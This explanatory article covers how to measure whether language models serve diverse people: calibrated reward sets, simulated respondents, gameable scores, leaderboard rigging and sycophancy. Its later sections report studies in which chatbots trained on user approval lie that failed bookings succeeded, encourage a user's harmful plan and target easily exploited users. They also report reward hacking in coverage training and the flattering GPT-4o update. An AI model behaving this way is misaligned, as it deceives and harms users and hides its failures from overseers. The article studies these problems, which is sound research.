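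Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use these sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so this permission does not cover most of researchers' tests of chatbots. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and models.

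### How much a label reveals about one person

Wang and colleagues tested how much demographics help predict individual answers. They used responses from 1,000 people in a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans in an international survey on national identity. Eleven open models received eight of a person's answers and predicted the probability of each possible answer to another question. The researchers then added the person's 15 demographic fields to the prompt and measured the change in error using the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the person's answer. The typical model's error fell by 3 percent in the first survey and 1 percent in the second. A statistical model fitted to other people's answers improved slightly less when given the same fields.

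Two groups can differ substantially even when knowing a person's group does little to predict that person's view. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally large group favour a policy. A forecaster who knows only that the population is split 50–50 has an expected Brier score of 0.50. One who also knows each person's group has a score of 0.48, an improvement of only 4 percent despite the 20-point gap between the groups. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of the people in it is known as the ecological fallacy.

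Wang and colleagues found 1,281 reliable differences of at least five points between pairs of demographic groups across 63 questions in the Pew data. Ali and colleagues found that men's and women's toxicity ratings differed on average, but agreement within each group was low.

Demographic labels are useful for finding out whether a model serves some group badly, but they predict an individual's preferences poorly. A developer who wants to tailor answers to individuals would do better to use each person's past judgments, which earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues found more predictive than demographics. Several methods use such judgments to represent disagreement without any demographic labels.

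### Grouping people by their votes

Without demographic data, a tester can group people by opinion, as OvertonBench does, by clustering those who vote alike on a set of statements. The tester records each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "neutral". With three statements, someone who voted (1, 1, −1) is close to someone who voted (1, 1, 0) and far from someone who voted (−1, −1, 1). The tester can then use the clusters in the worst-group formula in place of demographic groups.

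People who cluster together on one question may disagree on the next. Clustering also groups people only by their opinions. Suppose a model serves people badly because they write in a second language. If their opinions vary in the same way as everyone else's, they will be scattered across the clusters, and every cluster's average will look acceptable.

### Matching the split on every pair

Most preference datasets do not contain enough votes per person to form clusters. For these, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions instead of one. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the reward functions that favour the first equals the share of annotators who do:

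calibration error = average over prompts and pairs of (weight favouring the first answer − share of annotators favouring it)²

Suppose that, among the hundred people who hold views A, B and C, the 60 who hold A prefer B to C, the 30 who hold B prefer C to A, and the 10 who hold C prefer B to A.

| Reward functions | A over B | A over C | B over C | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
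| The people's actual votes | 60% | 60% | 90% | – |
| One, ranking A, B, C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Two, adding B, C, A with weight 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0.003 |
| Three, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 90% | 0 |

No single reward function can get the calibration error below 0.11 here. Adding a second removes nearly all the error, but neither function ranks C first, so neither represents the ten people who hold view C. Calibration error can therefore be low even when the reward functions leave out a small minority.

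Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known vote shares. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. If k annotators are picked at random and each one's preferences are used as an equally weighted reward function, the expected squared error on a pair that splits p to 1 − p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of 25 annotators must therefore achieve an average squared error of 0.01 or less, regardless of population size. This proves that a good set exists but does not show how to construct it, because nobody knows any annotator's complete preferences.

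The third result concerns extreme reward functions, which might endorse answers that nearly everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove these outliers without losing much calibration. A reward function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with the annotators more than twice as often as the best single reward function would. No reward function can meet this condition when the majority's average share of the vote is below two thirds, so the guarantee doesn't let a developer remove anything when disagreement is greatest. In MultiPref, for example, the majority's average share is 63 percent. Even the best reward function therefore disagrees with annotators at least 37 percent of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree more than 74 percent of the time. But a reward function that sided with the minority on every pair would disagree only 63 percent of the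 time.

The last result is that a set of reward functions calibrated on a large enough sample of pairs stays calibrated on new pairs, and that larger sets need more data. The error measured on a sample is too high, because a few annotators give only a rough estimate of the population's split. With n annotators per pair, this excess averages p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of the population that prefers one of the two responses. On an evenly split pair with four annotators, it is about 0.06, even for a perfect set. The excess is the same for every set of reward functions, so it doesn't change which one is best. But a tester needs at least two judgments per pair to estimate the excess and work out the remaining error.

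Halpern and colleagues build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first to match the vote shares and the next to predict the remaining errors, then readjust all the weights. They trained up to eight small reward models on each of four datasets. Three contain human votes, averaging between 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth uses scores from other models. On new prompts, sets of only two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six. The reward models also ranked new answers differently from one another.

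The comparison counts only which answer a single reward function ranks higher, so a conventional reward model gets no credit for expressing a 60–40 split through a small gap in scores. This is fair if the aim is to predict the results of training, because the size of the gap has little effect on them. However, Halpern and colleagues did not train a separate language model on each reward model or ask people whether they felt better represented.

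Their method also cannot reveal what the groups are. If people split 50–50 on every pair of three answers, half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, making B nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, making B the favourite of a third of them. The pairwise votes are identical in both cases, so a perfectly calibrated set could describe either population. Halpern and colleagues say that resolving such cases would require richer questions, such as asking people to rank several answers at once.

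### Sorting people into preference types

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, keep track of which votes came from the same person. They adapt an idea from psychology called the ideal point model, in which answers are points in a space and everyone prefers the answer closer to their own ideal point. Estimating a separate point for each person would take many votes. PAL instead learns a small number K of prototype points, p₁ to p_K, and describes person i as a mixture of them:

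ideal point of person i = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

Each person has their own weights w₁ to w_K, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two prototypes on a scale of answer length, one at 0 for people who like short answers and one at 10 for people who like long ones. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point of 3. Offered answers at 2 and 6, they are more likely to choose the one at 2, because it is 1 unit from their ideal point and the other is 3 units away.

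Training adjusts the prototypes, everyone's weights and the space until the distances predict the votes. For a new user, the system needs to estimate only the weights, which takes far fewer votes. In one version of PAL, the ideal points depend on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues report that PAL predicted preferences about as accurately as strong existing reward models on one dataset of text summaries and one of images. They also tested it on partly synthetic data built to represent different types of people. They suspect that ordinary datasets contain few differences for such a method to find, because strict instructions remove many of the differences between annotators.

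A mixture can only lie between its prototypes. In the example, someone who would like answers at 12 is given an ideal point of 10 at most. If such people are rare, training is unlikely to add a prototype for them, so people with the most unusual tastes are likely to be modelled worst. The method also needs a lasting identifier for each person, and a long history of votes under one identifier can reveal who that person is.

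### Scoring the least satisfied tenth

A tester measuring satisfaction doesn't need to divide people into groups. If people rate a model's answers to several prompts, the tester can average each person's ratings, then report the average for the least satisfied tenth of people. Among the hundred people, this gives 0 for Model 1, 0.1 for Model 2 and 0.6 for Model 3. These match the worst-group scores because the ten people who hold view C are the least satisfied tenth under Model 2, and under Model 1 they are no worse off than the others who don't hold view A.

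The worst-group score can be much higher than the average for the least satisfied tenth of people when dissatisfied people are spread across groups. Suppose there are two groups of 50. In each group, 40 people have a satisfaction of 0.9 and 10 have 0.1. Both groups average 0.74, so the gap between them is 0 and the worst-group score is 0.74. The least satisfied tenth of all 100 people average 0.1.

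Measuring the average satisfaction of the least satisfied tenth of people requires several ratings of the same model from each person, because otherwise the lowest tenth will mostly be people who happened to get a bad answer. Suppose everyone's long-run satisfaction is 0.6 and single ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest tenth will average about 0.25 after one rating each and about 0.51 after 16. In PRISM, each participant rated at most 24 opening answers from 21 models, or about one per model. Some people also give low ratings to everything, and they would fall in the lowest tenth however well a model served them.

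A low score for the least satisfied tenth shows that a model is failing some people, but not who they are, and all methods without demographic labels have this weakness. A developer who knew that this tenth were mostly over 70 could look for small print, unfamiliar slang or assumptions about technology. Without that information, the developer can only read the low-rated answers and guess. Anti-discrimination laws also protect people by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and religion, so a regulator usually needs to know how those groups fared.

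Testers can collect fewer demographic labels by training on unlabelled votes and asking a smaller sample of volunteers for demographic details at the testing stage. They can also keep the labels from the model. Wang and colleagues point out that in surveys, the analyst can compare groups using records the model never receives.

### Can a language model stand in for the missing groups?

A cheaper method is to have a language model answer as if it were a member of each group. This requires no recruitment and, if the people are invented, no personal data.

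Some early results were encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two studies that built "digital twins" of real people. A model received an interview or hundreds of survey answers from a person, then answered new questions as that person. In the first study, over 1,000 twins predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. In the second, which had over 2,000 twins, the figure was 88 percent, but the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested.

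Pew built digital twins of its own panel members from their demographic profiles and earlier answers. Its report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

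*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models by having them answer questions from ten American and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities, so a tester who relied on them to protect disadvantaged groups would get the least reliable results for those groups.

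Adding more simulated respondents barely reduces the error. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With randomly chosen real respondents, the same increase would cut the standard error from about 2.2 points to 0.7. The simulation's error comes from inaccuracies in how the model represents the public, which affect every simulated respondent. The error was 6.6 points for the whole population but between 10.4 and 13.8 points for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the pattern agrees with Pew's.

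Some simulations do better. In the European study described earlier, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted groups' answers slightly better than a statistical model did. How well a simulation works seems to depend on the model, the questions and the procedure, so a tester would need to compare it with real answers from the same groups to know whether to trust it.

### Measuring flattening and caricature

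A simulation can go wrong by making groups too similar or too different. Wang and colleagues measure both with a ratio:

ratio = simulated difference between two groups / real difference between them

A ratio of 1 is a perfect match. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model understates the difference, a ratio above 1 means it exaggerates it, and a ratio below 0 means it gets the direction wrong. Even when given a person's full profile and eight earlier answers, the typical open model had a median ratio of 0.21, so it produced differences about a fifth of their real size. The statistical model reached 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the other, which shows that the information was available.

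The typical model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the differences in their attitudes. In the Pew survey, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models had atheists more likely to say so. Larger models did better, but even the best, some of them commercial, reproduced only about 60 percent of the Pew differences, compared with 82 percent for the statistical model.

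To find out where the simulated differences came from, Wang and colleagues gave each model one person's answers together with another person's demographic profile. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the profile, but only 2 points when they grouped them by the true income of the person whose answers the model had been given. The model was relying on the profile and making almost no use of the person's own answers. A simulation like this can pass the common check of reproducing known differences between groups without representing the people in those groups.

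Wang and colleagues mostly found flattening, while Pew found exaggeration. Ratto found both, depending on the topic, and found that different models could distort the same group in different ways on the same question. An average ratio of model differences to real differences can therefore mislead. If two real differences are each 10 points and a model produces 20 points for one and 0 for the other, the ratios are 2 and 0, which average to 1, the same as if the model had reproduced both differences exactly. Reporting how many differences the model reproduces, misses and reverses, separately for each kind of label and question, is safer.

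All of these tests used survey questions. Judging whether an AI model's answer is satisfying is a different task, and simulated people may be better or worse at it. Wang and colleagues recommend first trying a simulation on questions that real people have already answered, and point to methods that use a small set of human answers to correct the simulated ones. Those human answers have to come from people whose groups are known, so a tester who wants to learn how well a model serves older people or Muslims still has to ask some of them.

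## Which scores can be raised without serving anyone better?

A score can mislead even when the tester recruits the right people, because it can be gamed, meaning raised without improving what it is meant to measure. A developer can train a model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone benefits. An evaluator can raise the score through the choice of question format, groups, AI judge or results to publish. Both can do this without meaning to. Annotators can deliberately misreport their preferences to pull the model their way.

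### Survey match rewards hedging

For the hundred people who hold views A, B and C in shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a flat guess of one third for each view has a total variation distance of ½ × (0.27 + 0.03 + 0.23) = 0.27. A model that always gives view A, the majority answer, has a distance of 0.4. The flat guess therefore scores better than a model that correctly identifies the majority view, even though it contains no information about these people. With three options, the flat guess scores better than always giving the most popular option whenever that option has less than two thirds of the population.

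Pairwise calibration has the same weakness. Two reward functions that rank every pair of answers in opposite ways, each given half the weight, together contain no information about anyone's preferences. Yet their calibration error for the hundred people is 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the best single reward function.

Jo's experiments with a small Llama model suggest how much hedging can improve a score. Adjusting the temperature, with one setting for all questions, cut the average Wasserstein distance from people's survey answers from 0.22 to 0.17. Training on survey data brought it to 0.13 on new questions. So more than half of the improvement could come from a setting that cannot change which option the model ranks first. This may help a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, because overconfident shares are a real error, but it does nothing for a user who asks the model a question.

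Evaluators can also change the score by changing the order of the answer options. When Williams and colleagues reversed the options in their survey comparison, the average answer of a model playing a liberal fell from 0.48 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original order, the model's liberal and conservative answers differed by only 0.04. An evaluator who tried both orders and published the better match would mostly be reporting the effect of the order. To address this, Williams and colleagues used each order for half of the samples, which requires no extra sampling.

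The defence against hedging is to compare the model with a flat guess, the check that exposed Mongolia's inflated score:

improvement on a flat guess = 1 − model's distance / flat guess's distance

A perfect match scores 1, a flat guess scores 0, and always giving view A scores −0.5. The baseline takes no extra work to compute, but the ratio becomes erratic when a population is nearly evenly split. If the shares are 35, 33 and 32 percent, the flat guess is only 0.017 away from the true shares, so a model with an excellent distance of 0.03 scores −0.8. Reporting both distances alongside the ratio avoids this problem.

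### Coverage depends on who counts the views

In OvertonBench, o4-mini covered two of the six opinion clusters on gun control, for a score of 0.33. The same answer would have scored 3/7, or 0.43, if the clustering had split one of the covered clusters in two and both halves still passed the threshold. Splitting an uncovered cluster instead would have lowered the score to 2/7, or 0.29.

Weighted coverage would stay at 0.66 throughout because it counts people rather than clusters, but it gives small minorities very little influence. The other defence is to fix the clustering rule before anyone sees the models' scores. OvertonBench has some protection because its algorithm uses only people's votes on each other's statements.

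A model can raise its coverage by listing more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained small models directly for coverage. They began with ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with several perspectives on each, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near duplicates, added to lists that had become too short, and kept 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

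The models learned to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user. A small similarity model then matched the listed perspectives to the reference ones, using each at most once. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it matched, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct formatting.

The main test scored each answer by another model's confidence, out of 100, that it expressed the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B averaged 27.3 when prompted to give several perspectives, and after training it averaged 47.2 without that prompt. The much larger GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2 with the prompt.

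Fu and colleagues also found gaming during training. When they removed the reward for avoiding repetition from a smaller model's training, its answers kept getting longer but covered no more perspectives, which they describe as reward hacking. On situations with five reference perspectives, coverage was 53.9 without that reward and 54.6 with it, while distinctness was 91.4 without it and 97.7 with it. The reward did not reduce coverage at the weight they chose, but a heavier weight on distinctness reduced it to 48.8.

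The reward does not penalise views that nobody holds. Suppose an answer matches three of five reference perspectives and then adds five distinct invented ones. Its coverage is still 0.6 and it contains no repetition, so its reward is unchanged, although its validity has fallen from 1 to 3/8. Each addition could also happen to match another reference perspective and raise the reward. In one published example, about playing video games when there is no work to do, the trained model listed ten perspectives, including the player's right to privacy.

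Fu and colleagues then tested their models on OvertonBench's questions with a changed judge prompt. Under the original prompt, the AI judge rates how well the whole answer would represent a particular person's view. Fu and colleagues instead had the judge assess whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, and told it not to mark an answer down just for including others. On this test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when prompted for several perspectives and 0.428 after training, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441.

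A reasonable argument for the change is that a measure of coverage should not penalize an answer for being broad. But the change also redefines success, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-model example, Model 3 covers none of the three views at the benchmark's usual threshold. Under the changed question, it would cover all of them with the same wording.

Fu and colleagues report no human ratings of coverage. People reviewed the training data and checked the AI judge's ratings of general quality, but they weren't asked whether the trained models' answers represented their views. The judge's scores can't show whether they did, given how differently the OvertonBench judge and real participants ranked models. The experiment does show that training can make a model cover more of a largely machine-written list.

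Pairing coverage with validity would expose invented views, but it could also penalize real views that are rare. A view held by 2 percent of people has a 30 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 60. If it were absent, an answer that included it would lose validity even though some people hold that view. Asking people directly is a stronger check, but it requires new ratings for every new model.

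### Worst-group satisfaction depends on the grouping

An evaluator who chooses the groups can change the worst-group score without changing the model or anyone's satisfaction.

| Groups | Model 1 (always view A) | Model 2 (one view at random) | Model 3 (all three views) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holders of A, B and C separately | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A separately, B and C together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
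| Two age groups with the same mix of views | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Merging B and C raises Model 2's score from 0.1 to 0.25, because the 30 people who hold B outnumber the ten who hold C, who are worst off. Grouping by age distorts the scores more. If young and old people hold the three views in the same proportions, Model 1 ties with Model 3, even though Model 1 gives 40 people nothing.

Evaluators can guard against this by naming the groups before they see any results, but a badly served group that nobody thought of will stay hidden. It would help to also report the average for the least satisfied tenth of people, since no choice of groups affects it, though that requires several ratings from each person.

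Groups can also game this measure themselves, by understating their satisfaction. If a developer can give only one view at a time and wants to do the best for the worst-served group, it should give each of the three views a third of the time. Suppose that the ten people who hold view C, a tenth of the population, report half of their real satisfaction. To equalise the reported scores, the developer has to give view C half of the time and the others a quarter each. Understating would gain them nothing if the developer maximised average satisfaction.

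### Strategic votes and duplicate answers

People can also misreport pairwise votes, but in a different way. Standard training ranks answers by Borda count, or average vote share. Suppose, as in the earlier example of pairwise calibration, that 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 10 rank them C, B, A, and that everyone votes consistently.

| Votes and candidates | A | B | C |
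| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest votes | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| 11 supporters of A claim to prefer C to B | 60% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Honest votes, two reworded copies of B added | 60% | 57.5% | 17.5% |

B wins as the compromise if everyone votes honestly, but A wins if 11 of its supporters pretend to like B least. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that we should expect annotators to act strategically once they understand the rule. A contractor who is paid by the vote and never told how the developer will use it has little reason to do so, but people who care about how a model treats a political issue and can vote as often as they like have more reason.

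*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem of annotators misrepresenting their preferences has no complete solution in general. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by doing this. The paper examines two existing methods, and neither is strategyproof. One is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group. For the other, the paper constructs a case in which a single annotator ruins the result for everyone else by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

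They also proved that, with k annotators, a fully strategyproof method delivers in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. For 40 annotators, the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5 percent. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter fails when everybody else disagrees with that person, and choosing between two fixed options fails when nobody likes either.

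One proposed compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median for each feature of an answer. Suppose five annotators want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. If the last one claims to want 5,000, the average rises from 300 to 1,200, but the median stays at 300. Under further assumptions, including that the model can vary each feature independently, annotators have only a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as they supply more data. Developers would need many votes from each annotator and a way to tell who cast each vote. The median also doesn't account for how strongly people on either side of it feel, so it can discard a minority's intense preferences.

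The last row of the table shows that the choice of candidate answers can have the same effect as dishonest votes. Adding two copies of B makes A the winner, because each version of B wins only half the votes against the other two versions. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward models can change substantially when a developer adds a near copy of an existing answer. They then had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Adding near copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art.

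Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other candidate, so near copies split the weight. In the table's example, if the three versions of B share the weight of one answer, B wins again. The method worked in the Paris test, but it requires a reliable measure of similarity between texts and a definition of the space of possible answers. If an embedding places opposite opinions close together, the method would treat them as copies. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their example does not show how often copies cause trouble in practice.

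### Private tests on a public leaderboard

An evaluator can inflate a score by testing several times and publishing the best result. If identical models take the same noisy test, the highest of two scores is on average about 0.6 standard errors above the true value, the highest of ten about 1.5, and the highest of 27 about 2.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million votes from Arena, the public voting website, and found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

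"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test in which two identical copies of one of Cohere's models scored 1052 and 1069 on Arena, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Publishing only the best score works because of this noise. The margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the copies' average.

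The size of the gain in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena also argues that when versions really differ, a good benchmark is meant to find the one people prefer. In a second test, two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097.

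Private testing also gives companies more of Arena's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. It improved little on other tasks. This suggests that a model can get better at answering one website's questions without becoming much more useful elsewhere. As Arena points out, an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

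Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions and see the results privately, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after release. Waiting for these votes delays the final score. It removes the luck from the winning score, but not any advantage from fitting the model to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

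Outsiders can also rig the votes. In simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), attackers raised their favoured model's ranking more by manipulating votes in all contests than by voting only when that model appeared. Votes in other contests can help because the Bradley–Terry formula links every model's score to the others'. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a similar weakness, which its researchers reported to Arena in August 2024. They also helped Arena develop defences.

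*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes that developers show each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and give less weight to votes from users who often choose the weaker model. This discounts careless votes, but it could also discount votes from people with unusual tastes, who may have good reasons to prefer the model that most people rank lower.

### Approval from users who are easy to exploit

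Honest ratings from real users can still reward a model for harming them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (This Williams is not the survey researcher above.) A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated as thumbs down, trained on these labels, and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

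In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, proposed taking medication from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called it a temporary loan.

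Most people would not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 percent would. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. In this experiment it could read a description of each user's character. In a further test without those descriptions, it had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who would reward harmful advice and in 20 percent of conversations with other users.

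Satisfaction scores can rise when a chatbot becomes more harmful. In an invented example, 98 users rate a chatbot at 8, and two rate it at 3 because it discourages a dangerous plan. If it starts to encourage the plan, those two rate it at 9. Average satisfaction rises from 7.90 to 8.02, and the average for the least satisfied tenth rises from 7 to 8. If the two users form one group and the other 98 form another, the worst-group score rises from 3 to 8.

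Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy did not detect the change when 2 percent of users were exploitable. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but reduced the harm only slightly, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of their plans, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

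The study used simulated users instead of real people, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. It therefore shows what training on approval can produce but does not measure how often this happens. The study also gives a reason to prefer annotators' ratings to users' ratings, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and so cannot single out the most gullible.

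Another defence is to have outside reviewers read a random sample of conversations. If a model behaves harmfully towards only 2 percent of users, reviewers need to read about 150 conversations, each with a different user, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. They would also need the tool's records to catch a false claim about a booking. Such reviews are expensive and intrude on private conversations, and the reviewers have to decide when a user's rating is wrong.

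### Which measures are easiest to game?

The ranking below puts the scores that are easiest to game first. It is a judgement based on how little someone has to do to raise each one.

| Measure | Reason for its place |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Coverage scored by an AI judge | A longer list or a new judge prompt can raise it, and no person has to like the answer. |
| 2. Survey match | Hedging needs no knowledge of the population, but a flat-guess baseline exposes it at no cost. |
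| 3. Worst-group satisfaction | The score needs real ratings, but the evaluator can choose the groups and a group can gain by complaining. |
| 4. Average satisfaction | There are no groups to choose, but training can find users who reward harmful answers. |
| 5. Win rate in blind votes by annotators | A model has to beat an opponent in the eyes of people it knows nothing about. Selective publication helps, but new votes remove the luck. |

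Coverage would move down to about third place if people rated the answers themselves, because a padded list would then have to satisfy the raters. The win rate would move up on a public website, where anyone can vote and companies have a commercial reason to try many versions. The win rate's place at the bottom doesn't show whether it measures the right thing, since Model 1 can beat Model 3 by 60 votes to 40 without any tricks.

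## Do better scores mean that users are better off?

Even a score that nobody has gamed may not track user welfare, meaning how well people's lives or tasks go. To find out, a researcher has to score several models, measure outcomes people care about, and see whether those outcomes improve as the score rises. These could include a correct decision, a finished program, a better grasp of an issue or less loneliness. The researcher has to measure them without using people's ratings of the answers, because otherwise the study would partly be comparing the score with itself.

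Researchers also need to check this for each group. In the invented figures below, the average outcome improves as the score rises, but each rise leaves ten people worse off.

| Model's score | Outcome for 90 people | Outcome for 10 people | Average outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 45 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 58 |

A score that predicts outcomes among existing models may stop doing so once a developer trains on it. Suppose more careful models also write longer answers. Length would then predict good outcomes, but training a model to write more would not make it more careful. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change a model's behaviour and randomly assign people to the different versions.

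### How preference and welfare come apart

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that researchers call preferences. Elicited preferences are whatever people report when asked, such as which answer is more helpful. Welfare preferences concern what is good for a person's own life. All-things-considered preferences also take in morality and other people's interests. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers indicate fairly well what they would immediately enjoy, but are poor evidence about whether the model should write the stories, all things considered.

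Elicited preferences can fail to reflect welfare for at least three reasons. First, annotators usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, but people's preferences change as they learn, reflect and adapt to what is available to them. Second, a user who believes a false claim has no reason to mark it down, which is why the simulated users in the earlier booking experiment approved of a chatbot that lied to them. Third, an answer can affect people who do not rate it. For example, advice about a quarrel with a friend can also affect the friend.

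Defenders of preferences can answer much of this well by counting informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Someone who knew all the facts would not approve of a false booking. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a reason to add up these preferences across people, including the friend. Denying that users' own preferences define their welfare is also uncomfortable, because a company or a regulator then has to decide what is good for them, and may well decide badly.

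Tan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. Their main objection is that people's preferences can change without their learning anything. A person may take up a new way of life, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more facts cannot settle which a model should serve. A model that serves only current preferences may also change them in ways the person would not have chosen. Tan and colleagues would rather train a general-purpose model to meet agreed standards for a good assistant, such as respecting the user's autonomy and refusing to harm others.

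Both sides can agree that ratings are evidence about something else. Tan and colleagues treat elicited preferences as "simply information as to what we truly care about", while a defender treats them as evidence of informed preferences. Either way, it takes experiments to find out how good the evidence is.

### Flattering answers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later the company began restoring the previous version.

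OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, it tried the new version on a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

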